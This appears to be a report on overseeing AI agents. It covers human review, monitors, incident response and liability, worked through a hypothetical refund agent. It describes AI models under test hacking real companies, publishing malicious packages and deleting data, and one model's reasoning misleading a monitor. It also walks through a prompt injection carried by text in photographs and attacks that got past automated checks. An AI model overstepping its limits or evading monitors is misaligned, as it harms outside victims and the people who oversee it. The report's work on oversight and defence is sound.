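People are also poor judges of their own attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden fault. The participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The retailer therefore can't rely on asking its reviewers whether they are paying attention.

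### Telling a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

IMDA recommends monitoring response times and the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. It also recommends looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

Response times are a useful but imperfect sign of how carefully people check an agent's work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the fault. An employee who approves a refund in eight seconds can't have examined the photograph properly, but a slow response doesn't prove that she was careful, since she may have been on the phone.

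A low override rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers never reject a valid request, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the retailer's staff reject two of every 100 requests. This 2% override rate could mean that the agent makes about two errors per 100 requests and staff catch nearly all of them, or that it makes eight and staff catch only a quarter.

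Planted errors can distinguish between these cases. The retailer adds two false requests a day to the queue for 25 days and counts how many of the 50 the staff reject. These are two possible results:

| | Attentive staff | Inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests rejected, per 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Estimated real errors, per 100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
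| Real errors approved, per 100 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

The estimate comes from dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught. Fifty errors are enough to tell these two cases apart but too few to give a precise figure. In the second case, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the retailer should base them on mistakes the agent has made. Approving a planted claim must not pay out any money. Staff should know that the retailer plants errors but not which claims are false. The retailer also needs to recheck some of the claims staff reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

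The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests something similar for automated decisions. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to test whether human review is meaningful.

Planting faults regularly may also keep people alert, but the effect may be brief. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but they suggest that one exercise a year would do little to keep people alert.

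### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

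Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). More interruptions therefore show that experienced users are paying some attention, not that they would stop a dangerous action.

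The study also looked at individual actions by other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the actions without information about checks that took place outside the data. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, companies could require approval for every irreversible action and still interrupt people fairly rarely. The refund agent would need approval more often because its main job is paying money.

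The best long-term evidence on review comes from programming, where a developer submits a proposed code change as a "pull request" and a colleague usually checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of these changes that developers later removed from the product did not increase.

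The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

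The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes if many had been obviously broken. But developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide that withdrawing the change is the best solution, so the rate misses undiscovered faults, faults fixed in other ways, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The number of failures can also grow while the percentage stays steady. If 2% of changes are bad, 1,000 changes include 20 bad ones and 2,000 include 40. He and colleagues found that reverts per developer did increase, though more slowly than pull requests.

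Customer complaints would be similarly misleading. People who wrongly lose a refund may complain, but those who receive too much money usually won't, so the retailer would learn little about overpayments from a steady complaint rate.

Other studies also find that AI-written code gets little review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes in open-source AI projects less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis accounted for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect differences between developers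 more than a general lack of care with AI's work.

### Software that watches the agent

Automated monitoring can examine every action without getting tired. IMDA describes three main methods:

- An alert responds to a fixed condition, such as an attempt to open a forbidden record or too many calls to one tool in a few minutes. It is predictable, but it catches only problems that someone has thought of.
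- Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a normal pattern. It could catch a fraud of $1,000 an hour that stays under the refund agent's cap, because the fraud would nearly double the usual hourly payments. The method can also mistake the Christmas rush for an attack, or miss a fraud that grows slowly enough to look normal.
- A second model can read the agent's messages and actions and judge whether they fit the task. It can recognise problems that are hard to describe in a fixed rule, but it can misjudge a case, and the text that deceived the agent may deceive it too.

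Each alert needs a planned response. IMDA suggests saving minor alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent after serious ones until a person has checked them. The retailer allows two hours for stopping the agent, so an alert about unusual payments must reach someone well before that time is up.

False alarms can bring back the fatigue that monitoring was supposed to relieve. Suppose five of the 1,000 daily requests are fraudulent, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 4% of the honest ones. It will raise about 44 alerts a day, of which only four or five are real. Checking them all at three minutes each takes more than two hours, and staff soon learn that an alert is usually wrong. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but probably let more fraud through.

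Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Deliberate attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got past it 12% of the time at first and 7% after improvements. In a separate outside test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against the newest Claude models with the check on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

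Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of the forbidden actions in its tests. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. A company that adopts such a monitor should test it with planted errors too, since its failure rate may differ on the company's own cases.

### Whether human approval is more than a formality

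Critics of human approval can cite most of this evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of those it allowed. Adding human review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point. A company that relies on human approval pays for the reviewers' time, gets little protection, and may blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Anthropic has since made automated review the default for most users of its coding agent.

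The usual reply is that companies should reserve human approval for a few consequential actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises organisations to match oversight to risk and allows lighter methods where the risk is lower. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People seem to engage more when decisions are broader and less frequent, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake.

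But reducing the number of prompts is probably not enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Expertise also appears to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers dealt with 57% of the hidden faults and beginners with 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Defenders of approval have in mind trained employees with enough time and good information to review a few important decisions. None of these studies tested that arrangement, so the case for selective approval, though reasonable, is still largely untested.

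Companies can also design the job to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the AI's output. At the retailer, staff could handle some refunds from start to finish each week, and their manager should not reward them for clearing the queue quickly.

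The retailer should keep approval for the 100 larger requests, since staff can spare five hours a day and mistakes on these requests cost the most. But the head of customer service should use the share of planted errors that staff catch to estimate her losses. If they catch only 24% even with better screens and more time, she should also make the payment tool wait for the warehouse's confirmation on expensive goods, so that a tired employee's approval alone is not enough.

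## Handling incidents in training, testing and use

Some failures will get past both the approvals and the monitors, so an organisation has to decide in advance who can stop an agent, how staff will find out what it did, and whom they must tell. These plans should cover testing as well as use. In the summer of 2026, several large AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

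### How models under test reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the same post, published on 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

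Anthropic gave a fuller account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), after finding a fourth case. All four happened in exercises that test a model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The same outside partner built every exercise. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

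One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

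Anthropic believes that none of these four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but isolation alone isn't enough. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Some tests need internet access, and testers then have to limit what the model can do with it.

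### A corrected diagnosis and a late discovery

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also concluded that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

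Automated monitors can also misclassify a real environment as simulated. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents, and its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far those figures apply outside a simulation, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and it has agreed to give METR, an evaluation organisation, wide access for an independent investigation.

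The fourth incident also shows that a failure in testing can go unnoticed for months. It took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. In its first review, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that needed a closer look. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

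Development therefore needs its own incident rules. Before the first test, a team should decide who can stop a run, who reads the records, and how to contact outsiders if something goes wrong. Modest agents need these rules too. Suppose the retailer's engineers replay 3,000 past refund requests on a copy of the payment system that someone has mistakenly connected to the real one. About 2,700 of those requests would be small, averaging $30. If the copy lacked the hourly cap, the test could pay out about $81,000 to customers whose claims the retailer had already settled.

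### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary advice on such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that companies using such agents may also apply the practices.

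The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. These measures can be explicit or implicit, which matters for Anthropic's cases because the prompts never listed the permitted targets. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

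"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the injection is not the primary cause of a control incident, though it can still be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies distinguish the two by saying that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without anyone telling it to.

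These invented events show how the definitions would apply to the refund agent:

- **Control incident:** The payment tool holds a $300 refund for approval, and the agent issues three $100 store vouchers instead. Nobody told it to avoid the limit.
- **Cybersecurity incident:** A customer's photograph contains hidden text that leads the agent to pay a false claim.
- **Near-miss:** An engineer finds that the test copy of the payment system is connected to the real one, just before a test begins.
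- **Neither:** The agent misjudges a photograph and pays an ordinary $30 claim that it should have refused.

Distinguishing control incidents from injections is useful because the remedies differ. After a control incident, the team has to look for the cause in the model, its instructions and its limits. After an injection, the team also has to find out how the attacker got in. But staff often can't tell which they are facing when an alert arrives, so a company should use the same emergency procedure for both and classify the event later.

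The agencies' descriptions of control incidents differ somewhat. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which would include many prompt injections but exclude incidents confined to a company's own test environment. An organisation writing its own procedure should use the longer definition in the guidance, since it covers failures that cause no outside harm.

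### Ten practices in five stages

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate the monitors and protect them from interference. |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, store it and study it. 6. Limit the harm and stop whatever the agent should not be doing. |
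| Recover | 7. Check that the agent's limits hold, and tighten them, before it starts work again. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Most of this follows established cybersecurity advice, including NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The assumption that the agent itself may look for a way around its limits is newer. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

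Several recommendations under the first practice address weaknesses in Anthropic's tests. Developers should state the task's scope and restrictions in the agent's instructions. They should limit network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and route any necessary connection through a monitored gateway. They should also be able to block or terminate the agent quickly. The network limit should take priority over better prompts because it is a structural control.

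Organisations should prepare their staff by running drills and setting criteria for judging how serious an incident is. The agencies leave standard severity scores to future work, so two companies could still rate the same incident differently.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI for this because testing produces too much data for people to read. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are one example. A sensible approach is to have AI search the records and people examine what it flags, with fixed network limits that work even if both miss something.

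Johnson adds that the agencies want developers to have policies on when to take a model or test offline. Executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, and know the risks before deciding.

### Who has to report, and how soon

The ten practices do not create a legal duty to report anything to the government. Some laws do, but each covers only certain organisations and events. The Paypers article on the RAISE Act gives the reporting deadlines for California and New York.

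| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
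| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Certain operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours, once the detailed rules take effect |

In September, important details of the US critical infrastructure rules were still uncertain, as a news report by Poireault (2026) explains.

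SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside the definition, because the company reported no injuries and found no attempt to conceal evidence. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but another developer might not disclose similar incidents.

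These laws are even less likely to cover most incidents with business agents. The retailer is not a frontier developer, so it would not have to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act even if its agent paid out thousands of dollars in false refunds. The GDPR would apply if the agent showed one EU customer another's address, but not if it only paid the wrong amount. An agent that deletes another company's product designs could cause great damage without triggering any rule in the table.

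The GDPR can also place the duty on the victim. If another company's agent broke into the retailer's customer database, the retailer would have to assess the breach and possibly report it within 72 hours, even if only the agent's developer had a complete record of what happened.

Organisations can still exchange information voluntarily. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange is especially important for near-misses, because companies can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

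### What the practices offer to victims

In an opinion piece titled *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

Under practice 2, the agencies ask developers to create a channel through which third parties can report incidents, and practice 8 covers coordination with those affected. Practice 3 helps outsiders less directly. A developer that monitors its agent well can stop an intrusion sooner, but it is monitoring its own systems, not the victim's.

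The criticism is more convincing about victims' rights. Because the practices are voluntary, they don't entitle a victim to prompt notice, records of the intrusion or help with repairs. A reporting channel is also of little use to a company that doesn't know it has been attacked or whose agent did it. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but it could not warn the victims of the January incident until it discovered it at least six months later.

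CISA has also advised organisations that might be attacked to contain intrusions by AI agents faster, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Better defences would limit the damage, but they leave the victim to do much of the work. The practices could usefully include a deadline for giving victims the part of the agent's log that concerns their systems, so that they know what to repair.

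### Gaps that practitioners named

Practitioners had identified several of these problems before the summer's disclosures. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its report, IR 8621, on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to work on updating its general incident guidelines and to explore new resources for model developers.

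Almost every company that builds on someone else's model faces an unclear division of responsibility for incidents. If a retailer's refund agent suddenly starts accepting false claims, the retailer has the customer messages and payment records, but only the model's developer knows exactly how the model was trained. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, treats the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers as a separate topic in its incident response framework. A contract should name a contact at the model's developer and state how quickly that person must respond.

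Companies also adopt AI faster than they update their incident plans, according to an abstract by Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (NIST, 2026). Saul argues that every phase of a traditional plan needs rethinking when the system under attack is a model or an agent. In the accompanying slides, Saul (2026) recommends listing the identities and keys the system uses, mapping its data flows, documenting how it fails, and drawing up a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what staff can isolate without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

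People also need to practice the plan. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play exercise in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. The retailer could run a similar exercise at three in the morning. If nobody stops the agent's payments within two hours, the $6,000 estimate of the maximum loss is too low.

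### A refund incident from alert to restart

In this invented incident, several customers discover that the refund agent treats text they add to their photographs as true. The retailer has set an alert for any hour in which the agent pays more than $2,000 without approval. The last column lists what the logs must already contain, because staff cannot recover most of it afterwards.

| Time | What happens | What must already be in the logs |
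|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:00 | The agent pays the first of a series of false $90 claims | The time, amount and order for each payment, and the identity of the agent that requested it |
| 14:35 | Payments over the past hour reach $2,010 and trigger the alert | The running hourly total |
| 14:50 | The employee on duty opens the alert | When the system sent the alert and who opened it |
| 15:00 | She withdraws the agent's right to pay, and new refunds go to staff | Who changed the permission, and which payments were still in progress |
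| 15:00 to 17:00 | Engineers save the evidence and find the cause | The customers' messages and photographs, every tool call and its result, the model's stated reasons, and the versions of all the agent's parts |
| Tuesday | They search for earlier cases and decide whom to tell | The same material from past cases, and every customer record the agent opened |
| Wednesday | They test a correction | The test cases and results for the current release |
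| Thursday | The head of customer service approves a limited restart | The limits in force, who approved them and when |

By 15:00, the agent has paid 19 false claims, worth $1,710, and about $1,110 in ordinary refunds. The hour's total of $2,820 is still below the $3,000 cap. The cap would have limited a larger attack, but the alert exposed this one.

The employee does not need her manager's permission to stop the payments. At the rate of the past hour, leaving the agent running for a full day would cost about $41,000. Handling the 900 smaller requests by hand would take staff 45 hours of work a day, which is inconvenient but much cheaper. The retailer can make this comparison before any incident and give everyone on duty the authority to pause payments. Only the head of customer service can restart them.

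The agent's stated reasons are misleading. In all 19 cases, it recorded that the carrier had reported damage, so the engineers first suspect a fault in the carrier's data. But the stored responses from the carrier show only that the parcels arrived. The false damage reports came from text in the photographs. If the retailer had kept the model's reasons but not the tools' responses, its engineers might have spent days repairing the wrong system.

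The incident is therefore a prompt injection and not a control incident under the agencies' definition. A search of older photographs finds six more false refunds of $70 each from the previous week, too few to trigger an alert. The total loss is $2,130.

The engineers next check the logs for any disclosure of personal data and find that the agent opened only the claimants' own orders, so the retailer has no sign of a breach to report under the GDPR. Without those log entries, the retailer could not rule out a breach and might have to notify the regulator as a precaution. Although no law requires it to, the retailer also tells the model's developer about the trick, because other companies' agents may be vulnerable.

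The engineers correct the fault by changing the payment tool. When the agent gives carrier damage as the reason for a refund, the tool now checks the carrier's record itself and sends any mismatch to staff. This works however a customer words the false report, but it does not protect against other false claims. The engineers add all 25 photographs to their hostile test cases. They also add genuine photographs with printed text, such as product labels, to check that the agent still accepts valid claims. Then they rerun the standard tests.

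On Thursday, the head of customer service reviews the results and signs a new acceptance of the risk. The agent restarts at the second stage of its original release plan, paying only 45 small refunds a day by itself. Staff check all of them, which takes a little over two hours. She will raise the limit when the checks show that the agent's error rate is back within her estimate.

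## Who answers for what an agent does

After the photograph fraud, the retailer's staff could explain what had happened, its engineers corrected the weakness, and the company bore the $2,130 loss. Nobody argued about responsibility, because one organisation had built the agent, run it and lost the money. Arguments begin when an agent harms somebody else, or when several companies contributed to it. People then demand that someone be "accountable", which can mean any of three things:

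- **Explanation:** Someone has to show the injured person, a regulator or a court what the agent did and why.
- **Fault:** Someone failed to take the care they should have taken.
- **Payment:** Someone has to compensate the injured person.

One party need not do all three. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful, and a careless engineer's employer usually pays for the engineer's mistake. Two invented cases show how the answers can differ:

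- **The refund:** Ten days after buying a $250 coffee machine, a customer tells the refund agent that she wants to return it but is about to travel. The agent replies that she has 60 days, although the retailer's terms allow only 30. She returns the machine on day 45, and the agent refuses to pay.
- **The leak:** The agent looks up orders with a search tool from an outside supplier. After an update, the tool occasionally returns the wrong customer's record, and the agent copies a woman's name, address and order history into a reply to a stranger.

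### Why agents make responsibility harder to assign

An agent's mistake is difficult to explain because engineers may be unable to reproduce it. If they rerun the coffee machine conversation, they may get the right answer, 30 days, every time. The reasons the model gave may also be wrong, as they were in the photograph fraud. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. These people must report important facts that they know or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".

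Kolt also sees an advantage of AI agents over human staff, since companies can design agents to record their activities automatically. In the leak, the stored response from the search tool would show where the wrong record came from, even if nobody could explain why the model did not detect it.

Fault is hard to assign because several parties could have prevented the harm, as with the unwanted plane ticket to Japan. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. In the leak, the supplier released a faulty update. The retailer's engineers didn't check that each record belonged to the logged-in customer. The developer had trained a model that overlooked the wrong name. Fault also tends to depend on whether a sensible person would have foreseen the harm, and an agent may reach its goal in a way nobody considered.

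The longer the chain of delegation, the harder it is for an injured person to get compensation. A human agent can normally appoint a helper only with the client's consent or in an emergency, and then answers to the client for what the helper does. An AI agent may pass work to another company's agent, which passes it to a third, and none of these programs can pay for a mistake. The injured person has to find a company behind one of them that a court can reach and that has enough money to pay.

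### The deployer's responsibility for its own system

The best-known decision on this subject concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused the discount.

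In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be wrong or misleading, and it must have been careless in making it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The tribunal found all five elements and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

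Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal described this argument as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Accounts of the case often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada instead of the tribunal, including a news report that appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for legislators.

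Air Canada also did not give the tribunal the contract terms it relied on or the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal rejected its contract defence and accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare. A company that cannot explain what happened may therefore have to pay more.

The coffee machine case is very similar. The customer had good reason to believe the retailer's own agent, and she would have returned the machine in time if it had given her the right date. A tribunal that followed the same reasoning would probably award her $250. The leak fits less well, because the woman didn't rely on a false statement. There, a tribunal could apply only the general principle that a company is responsible for the systems it uses to deal with customers.

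In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent can also pay, buy or delete things. But Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the reasoning cannot depend on the technology. If a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it would be strange to excuse it from responsibility for actions the software takes that affect her.

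### What agency law can and cannot offer

Agency law governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The leading American summary of this law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, requires an agent to be a person or an organisation, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. Kolt therefore uses the rules as a guide to how the law could develop.

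Two rules of agency law are especially useful. A principal is liable for harm an agent wrongfully causes if the agent acted within its authority or the principal later approved the act. A principal is also liable for foreseeable harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent.

In the refund case, the retailer authorised its agent to answer questions about returns but not to change the deadline. If a human shop assistant had made the same mistake, the customer could argue that the assistant appeared to have authority, and a secret limit on that authority would not count against her. In the leak, nobody authorised the agent to disclose the address. The second rule fits this case better because a court could ask whether the retailer was careless in choosing the search tool or supervising its use.

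The boundaries of an AI agent's authority can be unclear. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform. The instruction doesn't specify which platform, which customers to approach or what sales methods are acceptable. Human agents must interpret such instructions as their principal would reasonably want, and sometimes must ask for clarification. Developers could build AI agents to do the same, but that wouldn't settle who pays when an agent interprets an instruction badly.

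Agency law also relies on incentives that don't work on software. A human agent may behave well to earn a commission or avoid a penalty, but a court can't deter an AI refund agent by fining it. And if liability depends on how closely a principal controls an agent, a company could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who calls this a dangerous and perverse incentive. A sensible rule would consider how much control the company could have exercised, so that it couldn't escape liability by choosing not to supervise.

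### Negligence and the retailer's own records

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the state's general rule as liability for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care. Courts need a standard of ordinary care for agents, which is difficult to set while good practice is still developing. Voluntary guidance could help a court decide what a careful company would have done.

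The case against the retailer over the leak would be fairly strong. Ordinary software could have compared each record's owner with the logged-in customer before passing the record to the model. This check would cost the retailer little and prevent serious, foreseeable harm. The supplier would probably be at fault too, for releasing an update that mixed up customers' records.

The refund would be harder to judge. The retailer had tested its agent and accepted in writing that some decisions would be wrong. Both sides could use that document, because it shows that the retailer thought about the risk and set limits, but also that it expected mistakes and released the agent anyway. A court might consider the release reasonable if a wronged customer could easily reach an employee with the power to correct the decision. The retailer would look much more careless if the customer could appeal only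 to the same agent.

### Product liability in the EU

In the EU, some injured people won't have to prove carelessness, because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care. It counts software as a product, including software that customers use online, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the retailer would be one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products.

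Yet the new directive would help neither customer in the two test cases. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. The lost $250 doesn't count by itself because it is a purely financial loss. Privacy infringements don't count by themselves either, and the European Parliament and Council distinguish data leaks from the destruction of data. The woman whose address leaked could still seek compensation under the GDPR if it applied to her data, because the directive doesn't affect GDPR claims. If the stranger used her address to find and injure her, the injury would be a kind of damage that the directive covers, but she would have to connect it to a defect in the agent.

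An agent that deletes things is a better example of what the directive does cover. Suppose a family buys an agent to organise the files on a home computer, and it deletes their only copies of their photographs. Recovering the files costs €3,000. A claim would go roughly like this:

1. The family argues that the agent was defective because it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can't escape by listing every possible side effect in the instructions. If it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.
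2. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose what it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
3. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect was likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.
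4. The family can claim the full €3,000 from the agent's manufacturer. If a defective model caused the problem, they can choose to claim it from the model's developer instead. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

A manufacturer could still be liable if a prompt injection led its agent to cause damage. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and a security weakness can itself be a defect.

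Manufacturers have some defences. A model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished agent or from the agent builder's instructions. A manufacturer can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive protects only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a company's product designs, the company would have to rely on a contract or prove negligence.

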